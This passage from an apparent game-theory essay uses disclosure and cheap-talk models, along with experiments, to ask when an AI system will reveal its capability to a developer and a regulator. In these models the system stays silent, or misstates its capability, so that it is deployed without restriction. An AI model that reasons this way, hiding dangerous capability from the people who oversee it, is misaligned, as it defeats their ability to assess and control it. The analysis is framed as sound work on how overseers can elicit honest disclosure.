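In Case A, if both types stay silent, the developer learns nothing and deploys. A capable system gets 3 whether it proves H or says nothing, so it has no reason to disclose. A weak system gets 0 from silence and would get −1 by proving L. The regulator also learns nothing from silence and leaves both types alone. With the regulator, the weak system is the one that could prove its type, if L is provable, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

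In the five-level example, the best type left the silent group because it gained by leaving. Here the capable type already gets the action it wants by staying silent. The silent equilibrium with the developer therefore survives only if the prior would lead the developer to deploy without any evidence. At a prior of 0.2, the developer would shelve silent systems, and a capable system would gain 3 in Case A or 1 in Case B by proving H, so silence by both types would not be an equilibrium.

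Koessler's slides contain a game of the same form, with two actions and a threshold of 2/3. Above that threshold, the game has an equilibrium in which the expert always sends the same message.

Shishkin and colleagues show how much a sender can gain from a receiver's limited choices. In one version of their example, a seller earns money only by selling a product together with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer buys the bundle if she expects quality of at least 3/4. If the seller revealed quality exactly, he would sell the bundle a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that when quality is at least 1/2, he proves only that. The buyer then expects quality of 3/4 on average and buys, so he sells the bundle half the time. A seller whose quality is above 3/4 could prove more, but he has no reason to because he already makes the sale.

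More generally, Shishkin and colleagues find that the same setting can support full revelation, the sender's preferred equilibrium, and equilibria that give the sender any payoff in between. The AI system's preferred equilibrium is silence, which leaves the developer 1.8 worse off on average than full revelation. The theory does not predict whether silence or full revelation will occur.

### Changing the incentive to stay silent

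The developer can remove the silent equilibrium by adding an intermediate action. Suppose it can also offer a limited release, which is its best action when the probability of H is between 0.3 and 0.8, and that it keeps full release for higher probabilities. If both types stay silent, both now get only a limited release. A capable system can do better by proving H, so it does, and the developer can then infer L from silence. Koessler's slides give a general version for games in which every type ranks the receiver's actions in the same order and can prove its type. Full revelation is the only equilibrium if the actions are points on a line and the receiver's payoff is strictly concave in them, meaning roughly that each further step from its best action reduces its payoff by more than the last.

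Graduated restrictions would not do the same for a regulator when only H is provable. If the regulator restricted all silent systems lightly, a weak system would want to prove L to escape the restrictions but could not, and a capable system would stay silent to avoid heavier ones.

A small reward for proof also works with the developer. If the system receives 0.1 for certifying H, a capable system in Case A gets 3.1 by proving H and 3 by staying silent. This breaks the tie, so the developer can treat silence as a sign of L. The regulator needs a larger reward. When only H is provable, a capable system that proves H to the regulator loses 1 in Case A and 3 in Case B, and the reward has to exceed that loss. The regulator could then learn the type, but only by rewarding dangerous systems for identifying themselves.

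A small loss from proving H has the opposite effect. If producing a certificate lowers the system's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because it takes computing time, a capable system in Case A gets 2.9 by proving H and 3 by staying silent in the silent equilibrium, so it now strictly prefers silence. Full revelation to the developer also remains an equilibrium, because a developer that reads silence as L would shelve a silent system, leaving it with 0 instead of 2.9. This holds as long as the loss is no more than v_H, which is 3 in Case A and 1 in Case B. A developer that wants proof should therefore pay for the tests itself and announce in advance that it will not deploy without them. The announcement helps only if the system believes it, since the developer in this game cannot commit to a rule.

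### When silence has an innocent explanation

Costs can also prevent full revelation. In the five-level example, suppose proving a level costs a system the equivalent of 1.2 levels of release. A level 2 system that proves its level is left with 0.8, but it would get 1 by staying silent, even if the developer assumed that silent systems were level 1. Levels 1 and 2 therefore both stay silent, and the developer cannot tell them apart.

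In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, a sender may also stay silent because it has no evidence. Investors do not know whether a manager has any news to disclose, so a manager with bad news can say nothing and pass for one with no news.

In the five-level example, suppose that half of the systems at each level have no proof, perhaps because nobody has built a suitable test, and that proof is free for the rest. In equilibrium, systems at levels 3, 4 and 5 prove their level when they can, while those at levels 1 and 2 stay silent. The silent systems are then all those without proof, whose average level is 3, and the level 1 and 2 systems that withhold their proof. Their overall average is about 2.57, so a level 2 system does better by staying silent than by proving its level, but a level 3 system does not. If only one system in ten lacked proof, the average level of silent systems would fall to about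 1.7, and only level 1 systems would withhold their proof.

The two-type game gives a similar result. Let x be the probability that a capable system has no proof of H to show, and suppose that capable systems show proof when they have it. At a prior of 0.4, the probability of H after silence is

0.4x / (0.4x + 0.6).

The probability of H after silence exceeds the developer's threshold of 0.3 when x is above 9/14, or about 0.64. The developer then deploys silent systems, including all the weak ones. If x is 0.5, the probability is 0.25 and the developer shelves silent systems. A fifth of all systems (0.4 × 0.5) are then capable ones shelved by mistake. Better tests help because they leave fewer capable systems without proof, which makes silence stronger evidence that a system is weak.

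Having no evidence is a weaker excuse for silence if the sender could have collected some itself. Escudé finds that when a sender learns in secret, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender has discovered. An AI system that can attempt a demonstration at any time is more like this sender than like one of Dye's uninformed managers.

The same suspicion can apply to evidence a sender shows. In Lou's example, an assistant professor wants a pay rise from a dean, who thinks there is a 1/5 chance that the professor's research is good. The dean gives a small rise if that probability reaches 2/5 and a big one if it reaches 4/5. If the dean could see which tests the professor ran, the professor would choose one that raises the probability to 2/5 half of the time. If the tests are private, a professor who passes could run a decisive second test and show the result only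 if it was good. The dean knows this, so a professor who shows only the first result no longer gets even the small rise. The professor does better with a single stricter test that raises the probability to 4/5 when it succeeds. Likewise, a developer that sees an AI system pass only an easy test should ask why it has not seen a harder one.

### Whether people read silence sceptically

Experiments suggest that people draw the sceptical inference less often than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were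 accurate on average.

Hagenbach and Saucet tested whether scepticism depends on how welcome its conclusion is. They recruited 464 people, mostly students in Berlin, and made half of them senders. In each of ten rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a range that had to contain it, such as "3 to 5". The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess. Some senders earned more from high guesses and others from low ones, and receivers knew which. Nobody got feedback between rounds.

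The researchers scored each guess after a vague message on a scale from 0, at the end of the range best for the sender, to 1, at the end worst for the sender. When the number had no personal meaning for the receiver, the average score was 0.64 if senders wanted high guesses and 0.58 if they wanted low ones. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives and guessed the middle of the range would score 0.5. Both averages are well below 1, but they combine different kinds of guess, so they do not show that most people were slightly sceptical.

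For other receivers, the number was their own rank in an intelligence test, with 1 the best. When being sceptical meant concluding that they had ranked low, the average score was 0.11 lower than in the comparable neutral condition. When it meant concluding that they had ranked high, their scepticism did not rise significantly. Receivers who had solved more of the test's puzzles were more sceptical.

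Other experiments that Hagenbach and Saucet review fit the theory better. King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) found that unraveling failed more often when the sender was less likely to be informed, as Dye's model predicts. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) found that receivers can be sceptical even when senders do not all want them to hold the same belief, the situation that worst-case inference covers.

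Students guessing numbers are a poor stand-in for a company or a public authority, which can employ specialists and set rules for missing evidence. The results still suggest a particular risk for the developer. It has paid to train the system and wants it to be capable, so it may be reluctant to conclude from silence that the system is weak. It should at least get feedback, because customers will complain about a weak product. A regulator that wrongly leaves a capable system alone may get no feedback until someone misuses it.

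## Mutual discipline: public statements believed when private ones are not

When the system can prove nothing, its private statements inform neither receiver in Case A or Case B, because a weak system would claim the ability to the developer and a capable one would deny it to the regulator. Farrell and Gibbons showed that the same unproven statements can be credible when made to both receivers at once. They called this mutual discipline, because each receiver's presence keeps the sender honest with the other.

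### When a public statement is credible

Suppose the system publicly says "high" or "low" and both receivers believe it. A capable system that tells the truth gets v_H + w_H, because both receivers then act correctly. If it says "low", both err and it gets 0, so it tells the truth only if v_H + w_H ≥ 0. Likewise, a weak system tells the truth only if v_L + w_L ≥ 0. When both conditions hold, neither type gains by lying, and the receivers are right to believe the statement.

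Honesty with both receivers in private requires each of the four numbers to be at least zero. When statements are public, only the two sums must be at least zero, so a gain from one receiver can make up for a loss from the other.

In Case A, both sums are 2. A weak system that publicly claims to be capable gains 1, because the developer deploys it instead of shelving it, but loses 3, because the regulator restricts it. A capable system that publicly claims to be weak gains 1 by avoiding restriction but loses 3 because the developer shelves it. Both types do better by telling the truth, so both receivers can learn the type from a public statement that neither could trust in private.

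In Case B, both sums are −2. By making a false claim, the weak system now gains 3 from the developer and loses only 1 from the regulator, so no honest equilibrium exists in public either.

These conditions assume that nobody chooses at random. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, point out that random choices can let some information through in games where pure strategies allow none. Randomizing does not help in Case B. Suppose that, of any two public statements, the first makes the receivers think H is more likely than the second does. Compared with the second, the first raises the chance of deployment by x and the chance of restriction by y, neither of which can be negative. A capable system is willing to send the first only if x ≥ 3y, and a weak system is willing to send the second only if y ≥ 3x. Both can be true only if x and y are zero, so no public statement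 changes what either receiver does.

### The five cases

Farrell and Gibbons classify every game of this kind by whether full revelation is possible in private with each receiver and whether it is possible in public. The table gives example payoffs in the order v_H, v_L, w_H, w_L.

| Case | Example | Private, developer | Private, regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
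| One-sided discipline | 3, 3, −1, −1 | yes | no | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1, −3, −3 | yes | no | no |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1, −1, 3 (Case A) | no | no | yes |
| No communication | 1, −3, −3, 1 (Case B) | no | no | no |

In one-sided discipline and subversion, the developer and the regulator can also change places.

The missing combination is mutual subversion, in which each receiver could learn the type in private but neither could in public. It cannot occur here because, if both private channels work, all four numbers are at least zero, and so are both sums. This argument holds only for two types, since McLean (2008) found that mutual subversion can arise from cheap talk when the sender has three.

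Whether one receiver disciplines the other or subverts it depends on how much the sender cares about each. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that can speak credibly to the capital market but would say anything to keep a potential rival out. If access to capital matters more to the firm, the rival can learn something from the firm's public statements. If keeping the rival out matters more, the capital market can no longer believe those statements. Similarly, recommendation letters may be confidential because the writer may be less honest if the candidate will read them.

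Mutual discipline is possible under only two patterns of payoffs. In the first, the developer's private channel fails because v_L is negative, so honest public talk requires w_L to be positive. The regulator's private channel must also fail, so w_H must be negative, which requires v_H to be positive. These are the signs in Case A, where the system wants to look capable to the developer and weak to the regulator whatever its type. The second pattern reverses every sign, so the system always wants to be shelved and restricted. Public talk could not discipline a system that wanted both receivers to overrate it, because the same lie would benefit it with both.

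Firms face the same opposing incentives when investors and competitors read the same statement. Goltsman and Pavlov cite Frank Gigler's 1994 work on a firm that discloses information about demand for its product. According to the survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), Gigler used a variant of Crawford and Sobel's model to explain why voluntary disclosure is limited. A firm seeking capital wants investors to think demand is strong, but the same news may attract a competitor. Investors therefore have a reason to believe a report of strong demand. The competitor has a reason to believe a report of weak demand, since it could drive investors away. The firm's statement can inform both without an audit, provided that neither incentive is much stronger than the other.

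This analysis assumes that receivers respond only to what they believe. Farrell and Gibbons give an example from the 1970s where this fails. Many firms were slow to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered both their reported profits and their taxes. One explanation is that they wanted investors to see high profits. But their profit reports were not cheap talk, because a firm's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports, whatever the tax authority believes. A regulation that restricted every system with a reported score above a fixed level would fall outside the model for the same reason.

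### When the system prefers to stay inscrutable

Both receivers prefer full revelation to learning nothing, since better information can only help them here. A sender facing a single receiver with two actions has the same preference, because once the receiver believes the sender, the sender can bring about either action, including the one the receiver would have chosen without information.

The same argument holds for two receivers when the prior lies outside the range between their thresholds. At a prior of 0.2 in Case A, if the receivers learn nothing, the developer shelves the system and the regulator leaves it alone. A capable system then gets 0 but would get 2 if both receivers knew its type. A weak system gets 2 either way.

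Farrell and Gibbons argue that the uninformative equilibrium would not last in such a game. The capable system could unexpectedly announce that it is capable and explain that it gains if the receivers believe this, while a weak system would lose by making the same claim. The receivers can check this from the payoffs, since a weak system would fall from 2 to 0, so they have good reason to believe the announcement. In Farrell's terms, the uninformative equilibrium is not "neologism-proof". Farrell and Gibbons therefore expect honest public talk when it is possible and the prior lies outside the range.

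At a prior of 0.4, by contrast, both types get their best outcome, deployment without restriction, if the receivers learn nothing. If the receivers believe a statement, "high" leads to restriction and "low" leads to shelving, so neither type has any reason to make one.

More generally, when the prior lies between the thresholds, a capable system prefers to reveal nothing if w_H is negative, and a weak system does if v_L is negative. In Case A, the same two values make private talk fail. The opposing temptations that allow honest public statements therefore also make both types prefer to reveal nothing.

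In one-sided discipline, at least one type does not prefer silence, but the system can still prefer it on average, before it knows its type. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 1, −3 and 2, in the order used above, and the prior is 0.4. If nobody learns the type, a capable system gets 4 and a weak one gets 2, for an average of 2.8. If everybody learns it, they get 1 and 3, for an average of 2.2. In full communication, neither type loses by being known, so the system cannot prefer silence on average.

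A sender that prefers silence and can choose where to speak may avoid the channel in which it could be honest. Farrell and Gibbons expect some senders to refuse to speak in public while making meaningless statements in private. In Case A at a prior of 0.4, a public hearing therefore allows both receivers to learn the type but does not ensure that they will. Farrell and Gibbons also ask what a listener should infer from a sender's choice of channel, but their model is too simple for this question. If each type chose a different channel in the model, the choice alone would reveal the type and leave the sender nothing to add.

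### When capability is a matter of degree

With two types and no random choices, talk reveals everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov study a model in which talk can also reveal part of what the sender knows. The sender knows a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each receiver chooses an action on a continuous scale. The sender wants both actions to equal θ, while receiver i wants its own action to equal θ + b_i, where b_i is its bias. In their leading examples, each player's loss is the squared distance from the action it wants.

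θ can stand for the AI system's capability, the developer's action for the breadth of release, and the regulator's action for the strictness of control. With a negative bias, the developer would release less widely than the system wants, which gives the system a reason to overstate its capability. With a positive bias, the regulator would be stricter than the system wants, which gives the system a reason to understate its capability. The fit is loose because a system modelled this way wants the regulator to impose some control, in proportion to the system's capability.

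A single receiver with a large bias learns nothing. Suppose the sender can say only "below c" or "above c". The receiver responds to the midpoint of the range plus its bias, so it chooses c/2 + b or (1 + c)/2 + b. A sender at exactly c must find both responses equally good, which gives

c = 1/2 + 2b.

This lies between 0 and 1 only if b is between −1/4 and 1/4. With a larger bias in either direction, the sender cannot credibly make even this rough distinction.

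In private, Goltsman and Pavlov show, the sender treats each receiver as if the other did not exist. In public, it behaves as if it were speaking to one receiver with the average of the two biases. A line of algebra shows why. If a statement leads both receivers to expect θ to be m, they choose m + b_1 and m + b_2, and the sender's total loss is

(m + b_1 − θ)² + (m + b_2 − θ)² = 2(m + b̄ − θ)² + (b_1 − b_2)²/2,

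where b̄ is the average bias. The last term is the same whatever the sender says, so only the average affects its incentive to lie.

If the receivers' biases are −1/2 and 1/2, neither receiver can learn anything in private. The biases average 0, so the sender can reveal θ exactly in public, which is the strongest form of mutual discipline. If the biases are 0 and 1/2, the unbiased receiver can learn θ exactly in private, while the biased receiver can learn nothing. These biases average 1/4, which is just large enough to rule out any informative public statement, so the biased receiver's presence subverts communication with the unbiased one.

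The system can reveal θ exactly in public only if the two biases average to zero. With biases of −1/2 and 0.4, the average is −0.05, and the system can credibly distinguish only three ranges of θ. With quadratic losses, the average is weighted by how much the system cares about each receiver. If it cared three times as much about the developer, with a bias of −1/2, as about the regulator, with a bias of 1/2, the weighted average would be −1/4 and its public statements would carry no information.

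When one receiver is unbiased and the other's bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, the unbiased receiver learns θ exactly in private and the other learns nothing. In public, both learn only which of two ranges θ is in. At a bias of 1/4, the sender's average loss is about 0.135 in public and 0.146 in private, so it prefers public talk. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29, above which the sender prefers private talk. The boundary between subversion and one-sided discipline is gradual here, as Farrell and Gibbons anticipated in their remarks on games with three types.

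Goltsman and Pavlov's receivers act separately, whereas in *Going Public* the members of a group vote on a project that a chair proposes. In private, a chair who wants the project to pass always sends each member the message most likely to win that member's vote, so the messages carry no information beyond the proposal itself. When payoffs are linear in the unknown state, public talk does strictly better than private talk only if two members are "conflicting allies", meaning that each shares some interests with the chair but they are in conflict with each other. The chair can gain one of these members' trust by publicly siding with that member.

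### Experiments with two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases with 48 Princeton students in four sessions. A computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then told one or two receivers "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Each receiver chose between two actions, and everyone earned points that were later exchanged for money. The students played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds in which two receivers saw the same message. Each two-receiver game combined two of the earlier one-receiver games. Roles and groups changed at random every round.

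The mutual discipline game had the same structure as Case A, with stakes of 20 and 10 points in place of 3 and 1. The table gives the percentage of senders who told the truth and of receivers who acted as if the public message were true. Both percentages should be 100% where theory predicts honest talk and about 50% where it predicts uninformative talk, because a random message is true half the time.

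| Game | Truthful in private, to receiver 1 / receiver 2 | Truthful in public | Acted on public message, receiver 1 / receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97 / 96 | 100 | 98 / 97 |
| One-sided discipline | 96 / 72 | 92 | 97 / 17 |
| Mutual discipline | 43 / 63 | 94 | 95 / 92 |
| Subversion | 97 / 72 | 80 | 22 / 69 |
| No communication | 72 / 63 | 56 | 55 / 70 |

Mutual discipline made senders much more truthful. They told the truth about half the time in private and 94% of the time in public. Receivers changed less because they already trusted private messages too much, with more than 80% acting on the message in these two games. Across ten comparisons between a one-receiver game and the two-receiver game built from it, senders changed as predicted in all ten and receivers in eight.

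The clearest failure was in one-sided discipline. Senders were honest 92% of the time, but only 17% of the receivers who had a conflict with the sender acted on what they heard. If they had ignored the message, about 50% would have chosen the same action by chance, so most of them seem to have taken it for a lie. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they focused on their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other receiver, whose presence made the sender honest. Such mistakes became less common with experience. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a system's public statement because the system has a motive to mislead it, without considering how the developer's response to the lie would hurt the system.

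Everyone in these sessions played the private games first, which may have affected their later choices. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a later version with eight sessions, two of which began with the two-receiver games, and report the same main finding. The design could not show whether senders would choose to stay inscrutable, because they had to say "heads" or "tails". Both receivers in the mutual discipline game also had a threshold of 1/2, so uncertainty would not lead the receivers to different actions over any range of priors.

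Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap talk with two audiences*, also found that public communication disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. They analysed their data with a level-k model, which classifies people by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. The same people reasoned fewer steps ahead when communication was public, which suggests that some did not work out how the two audiences' interests offset each other.

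In Li and Peeters (2016), *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, the receivers' payoffs depended on each other's actions. One student played an established firm that knew whether a market was small, medium or large, and two others decided whether to enter it. The firm always wanted to keep both out, so it was tempted to tell both the same lie, and theory predicts that its public messages carry no information. Across the whole experiment of 216 students, senders were more truthful than predicted, saying "large" 19% of the time when the market was large and 10% when it was not. Receivers responded to the messages but gained little from them. The number of entrants was efficient 34% of the time with messages, 32% without them and 80% when everyone knew the market's size.

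### Why mutual discipline disappears when proof is available

Now suppose both types can prove what they are. A private channel to either receiver then fails only if both of the system's payoffs from that receiver are negative. Mutual discipline requires both private channels to fail, so all four payoffs would have to be negative.

When the four numbers are negative, full revelation is not an equilibrium in public either. If it were, a capable system would get v_H + w_H and a weak one v_L + w_L. Either could instead stay silent, and the receivers would have to choose a response. The table shows what each type would gain by staying silent.

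| Response to silence | Gain to a capable system | Gain to a weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy and restrict | 0 | −(v_L + w_L) |
| Shelve and leave alone | −(v_H + w_H) | 0 |
| Deploy and leave alone | −w_H | −v_L |
| Shelve and restrict | −v_H | −w_L |

Every entry other than 0 is positive, because the four payoffs are negative. At least one type is strictly better off staying silent, whatever the receivers do. This holds even if the developer and the regulator draw different conclusions from the silence, so the result does not rely on the common belief condition.

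One provable type is enough to rule out mutual discipline. If only H is provable, both private channels fail only when v_H and w_H are both negative. In public, the receivers would have to read the weak system's unproven message as L. A capable system could send that message and get 0, which is more than v_H + w_H. The same argument applies to v_L and w_L if only L is provable.

Mutual discipline therefore substitutes for missing proof. In Case A, the developer cannot trust a private claim of H because a weak system can make it too. Making the claim in public solves this because a false claim would hurt the weak system with the regulator. A certificate of H also solves it, because a weak system cannot produce one. If L is provable too, a weak system can show the regulator its certificate in private. Each receiver can then learn the system's type without the other present.

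An AI system that can prove H but not L falls between these situations. In both running cases, private channels then inform the developer but not the regulator. A public channel can still help the regulator. Full revelation in public now requires only v_H + w_H ≥ 0, because a weak system cannot forge the certificate. In Case A this sum is 2, and the result is one-sided discipline, in which a capable system may publish its proof and accept the restriction because the developer would shelve it if it stayed silent. In Case B the sum is −2, and a capable system would rather be shelved and left alone than deployed and restricted. The developer can then obtain the proof only in private, and the regulator cannot obtain it through either channel.

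## Mutual subversion: private certificates that inform both receivers when public ones do not

Suppose that in Case B both types can prove what they are. Each receiver can then learn the type from a private message, but neither can learn it from a public one. This is mutual subversion, which is not among Farrell and Gibbons's five cases. Koessler found that certification rules out mutual discipline and makes mutual subversion possible. The conditions below are calculated from the running game, which, like Koessler's, has two types, two receivers and two actions for each receiver.

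A receiver who sees a certificate has nothing left to infer, so the outcome depends on how the receivers respond when they see none. "Silence" here means any message that proves nothing, including an unsupported "high" or "low".

When certificates are private, the developer can interpret silence as L while the regulator interprets it as H. A capable system then proves its type to the developer and a weak one proves its type to the regulator, so both receivers learn the type in either case. Either type gains 1 from one receiver and loses 3 to the other, for a total of −2.

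The developer and the regulator can draw these opposite conclusions because each sees only its own messages, and a system that has told the developer nothing may have told the regulator something. If messages are public and the system discloses nothing, both know that neither has been told anything.

### One silence, one belief

If both receivers hold the same belief after a public silence, that belief falls into one of three ranges. A system that certifies its type gets v_H + w_H if it is capable and v_L + w_L if it is weak. Comparing these payoffs with those from silence gives the condition under which neither type gains by withholding its certificate.

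| Belief in H after silence | Response | Capable system gets | Weak system gets | Neither type gains by silence if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | shelve, leave alone | 0 | v_L + w_L | v_H + w_H ≥ 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | deploy, leave alone | v_H | w_L | w_H ≥ 0 and v_L ≥ 0 |
| above 0.6 | deploy, restrict | v_H + w_H | 0 | v_L + w_L ≥ 0 |

The receivers need only one belief that works, so public full revelation is an equilibrium if and only if v_H + w_H ≥ 0, or v_L + w_L ≥ 0, or both w_H ≥ 0 and v_L ≥ 0. Case A meets the first two conditions, since both sums are 2.

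Case B meets none of these conditions. Either type gets −2 by certifying. A capable system (H) that stays silent gets 0 if the receivers take silence for L, and a weak system (L) that stays silent gets 0 if they take it for H. If silence leaves them unsure, both types get 1 by staying silent. However the receivers interpret silence, at least one type withholds its certificate, so no public equilibrium reveals the type.

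Allowing the developer and the regulator to randomize does not change this conclusion. At a belief of exactly 0.3, the developer is indifferent and could randomize, but a capable system would still get at least 0 from silence. At a belief of exactly 0.6, the regulator is indifferent and could also randomize, but a weak system would still get at least 0.

If the developer responded to silence by shelving the system and the regulator by restricting it, either type would get −3 from silence and would rather certify. This pair of actions makes the private channels work. Each action is reasonable under some belief, but no shared belief justifies both.

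Koessler's lecture slides give a parallel example with a single receiver. An expert of either type would rather be taken for the other, so certificates alone do not make the expert reveal its type. The slides add a third action for the decision-maker that is bad for the expert and, in both states, worse for the decision-maker than the alternatives. The threat of that action would make the expert certify, but no belief could justify carrying it out. In Case B, the threat to shelve and restrict fails in the same way, although each receiver's action would be reasonable on its own.

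### The order of the thresholds

The middle row of the table depends on the developer changing its action at a lower probability than the regulator. Suppose their thresholds are swapped, so that the developer deploys only above 0.6 and the regulator restricts above 0.3. The developer now worries more about releasing a poor product than about missing a good one, and the regulator worries more about missing a danger than about restricting needlessly. At a shared belief of 0.45, the developer then shelves the product and the regulator restricts. In Case B, either type gets −3 from silence and −2 from certifying, so public communication is again fully revealing.

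With the thresholds reversed, the condition in the middle row becomes v_H ≥ 0 and w_L ≥ 0, which Case B satisfies. At a prior between 0.3 and 0.6, the silent equilibrium also disappears, because uninformed receivers would take the two actions the system likes least. If the thresholds were exactly equal, both receivers would be indifferent at that belief and could choose to shelve and restrict, so revelation would depend on that single value.

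With the original order, mutual subversion occurs exactly when v_H and w_L are at least zero, w_H is below −v_H, and v_L is below −w_L. The sums v_H + w_H and v_L + w_L must both be negative, so each can include at most one nonnegative number. Both private channels work only if at least one number for each receiver is nonnegative. The nonnegative pair must therefore be either v_H and w_L or v_L and w_H. In the second case, the middle reading of silence restores public revelation, so only the first produces mutual subversion.

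These preferences are fairly ordinary. The system always wants deployment without restriction and loses more from an unwelcome finding than it gains from a welcome one. The receivers' usual response to uncertainty already gives such a system what it wants, and no shared belief can produce the response it wants to avoid.

### What the system gains in public

Koessler also found that under mutual subversion the sender is always better off with public communication. The proof is short in the running game. A system communicating in public can always certify its type and get v_H + w_H or v_L + w_L, the same payoffs it gets when both receivers learn its type in private. So no public equilibrium can leave either type with less. At least one type gets strictly more, because whatever the receivers infer from silence, some type does better by staying silent than by certifying.

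The size of the gain depends on the prior. Without random choices, the two types in Case B must send the same public message, which amounts to silence. The table compares the payoffs from silence with those from two private outcomes, listing the capable system's payoff first and the weak system's second.

| Prior | Public silence | Private, both receivers learn the type | Private, the system's best equilibrium |
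|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, −2 | −2, −2 | 1, −2 |
| 0.4 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 1, 1 |
| 0.7 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 | −2, 1 |

The last column limits what we can conclude from the proof. Full revelation is possible in private but not guaranteed, and the system may do better in another private equilibrium. At a prior of 0.2, an uninformed regulator leaves the system alone, so both types can stay silent to the regulator while a capable system proves H to the developer. The capable system then gets 1, compared with 0 in public. At 0.7, an uninformed developer deploys, and a weak system can prove L to the regulator alone. The public channel's advantage for the system is therefore relative to full revelation in private. A system that expected to keep one receiver uninformed in private would have no reason to prefer the public channel.

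Koessler found that outside mutual subversion, the sender may prefer either channel. For example, suppose v_H and v_L are both −1, w_H and w_L are both 3, both types are provable, and the prior is 0.4. In private, the regulator learns the type, but the developer does not and so deploys every system. The capable system gets 2 and the weak one gets 3. In public, both receivers learn the type and each system gets 2, so the sender gets 0.6 more on average in private.

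### Where the common belief condition comes from

The analysis of public silence so far assumes that the developer and the regulator draw the same conclusion from it. Without this common belief condition, mutual subversion could not occur. If private certificates inform a receiver, that receiver has a response to silence from which neither type gains. If both receivers respond this way to public silence, each type's total gain from silence is the sum of two amounts that are zero or negative, so neither type withholds its certificate. This argument applies whenever the AI system's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two receivers.

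The condition belongs to the strong version of sequential equilibrium, a concept that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. In an equilibrium where every system certifies, silence has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what receivers should infer from it. Kreps and Wilson imagine that every type occasionally makes a mistake, apply Bayes' rule to the mistakes, and then let the mistakes become ever rarer. A belief is acceptable if this procedure can produce it in the limit.

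Suppose a capable system falls silent by mistake once in a thousand times and a weak one once in a hundred. At a prior of 0.4, the probability of H after silence is

(0.4 × 0.001) / (0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.01) ≈ 0.06.

Swapping the two rates makes the probability about 0.87. Making both mistakes a million times rarer changes neither figure, because only the ratio of the rates matters. The procedure therefore allows almost any belief after silence, but both receivers must hold the same one, because a single system makes the mistakes. Weaker definitions of equilibrium don't restrict beliefs after unexpected messages, so the developer may conclude L while the regulator concludes H.

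A stricter rule would require receivers to attribute any deviation to a single type. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, study public announcements of certifiable information and characterise the games in which full revelation is a sequential equilibrium under this rule. In the running game, receivers would have to treat silence as proof of L or as proof of H, and some revelation would be lost. With payoffs of −2, 1, 1 and −2, both sums are −1, so neither belief supports full revelation. But if silence leaves the receivers' belief at 0.45, they deploy and leave the system alone, which gives either type −2. Certifying gives −1, so both types certify.

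The condition requires more than publicity, though the two are easy to confuse. Williams explains in *Publicity and commitment to believe* that the standard analysis treats information as public when everyone in a group believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. The system's silence can be public in this sense to the developer and the regulator, but they may still disagree about what it shows. Koessler's condition requires them to agree on that too, which assumes that they start from the same prior, have the same other evidence, and explain the silence in the same way.

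#### Different priors

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a person's odds on H after a signal equal their prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the signal is under H than under L. Two people who see the same signal and agree on that multiplier, but have different priors, therefore end up with different probabilities.

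After silence, the developer shelves only if its odds on H are below 3/7, and the regulator restricts only if its odds are above 3/2, which is 3.5 times as high. Silence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so for both to happen, the regulator's prior odds must be more than 3.5 times the developer's. If the developer's prior probability of H is 0.4, the regulator's must exceed 0.7.

Suppose the regulator's prior probability that the system is capable is 0.75, and that a capable system is 0.6 times as likely as a weak one to fall silent by mistake. Silence then lowers the developer's probability to about 0.29 and the regulator's to about 0.64. The developer shelves, the regulator restricts, and in Case B both types prefer to certify, so mutual subversion disappears. Kartik and colleagues cite a proof by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that no signal can move two such people in opposite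 directions, so silence could not have lowered one belief and raised the other.

The disagreement helps only if the regulator thinks the system is more capable than the developer does. If the developer is the more confident of the two, the problem remains. More shared evidence, short of proof, does not remove a helpful disagreement. Kartik and colleagues show that each person expects evidence to narrow the gap between the two probabilities on average, but the ratio of the odds, which is what matters here, stays the same.

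Different priors do not always help disclosure. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models a sender and a receiver who start from different priors, and the sender dislikes it when the receiver perceives that they disagree. The sender then discloses only part of the information, and what is disclosed tends to confirm the prior of whichever of the two is more confident.

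#### Different evidence

Receivers who share a prior may still know different things when the AI system stays silent. The developer may have run internal tests, and the regulator may have commissioned its own. Whether this difference restores revelation depends on the kind of evidence.

Suppose the developer has a private test that catches half of all capable systems and never flags a weak one, and the regulator has a private check that clears half of all weak systems and never a capable one. Suppose also that silence alone would raise the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.45. If the developer's test finds nothing, the developer puts the probability at about 0.29 and shelves the system. If the regulator's check does not clear the system, the regulator puts the probability at about 0.62 and restricts it. In Case B, a capable system that stays silent is always restricted and has an even chance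 of being deployed, so its average payoff is −2.5. A weak system that stays silent is always shelved and has an even chance of avoiding restriction, which also averages −2.5. Both therefore prefer to certify, which gives −2.

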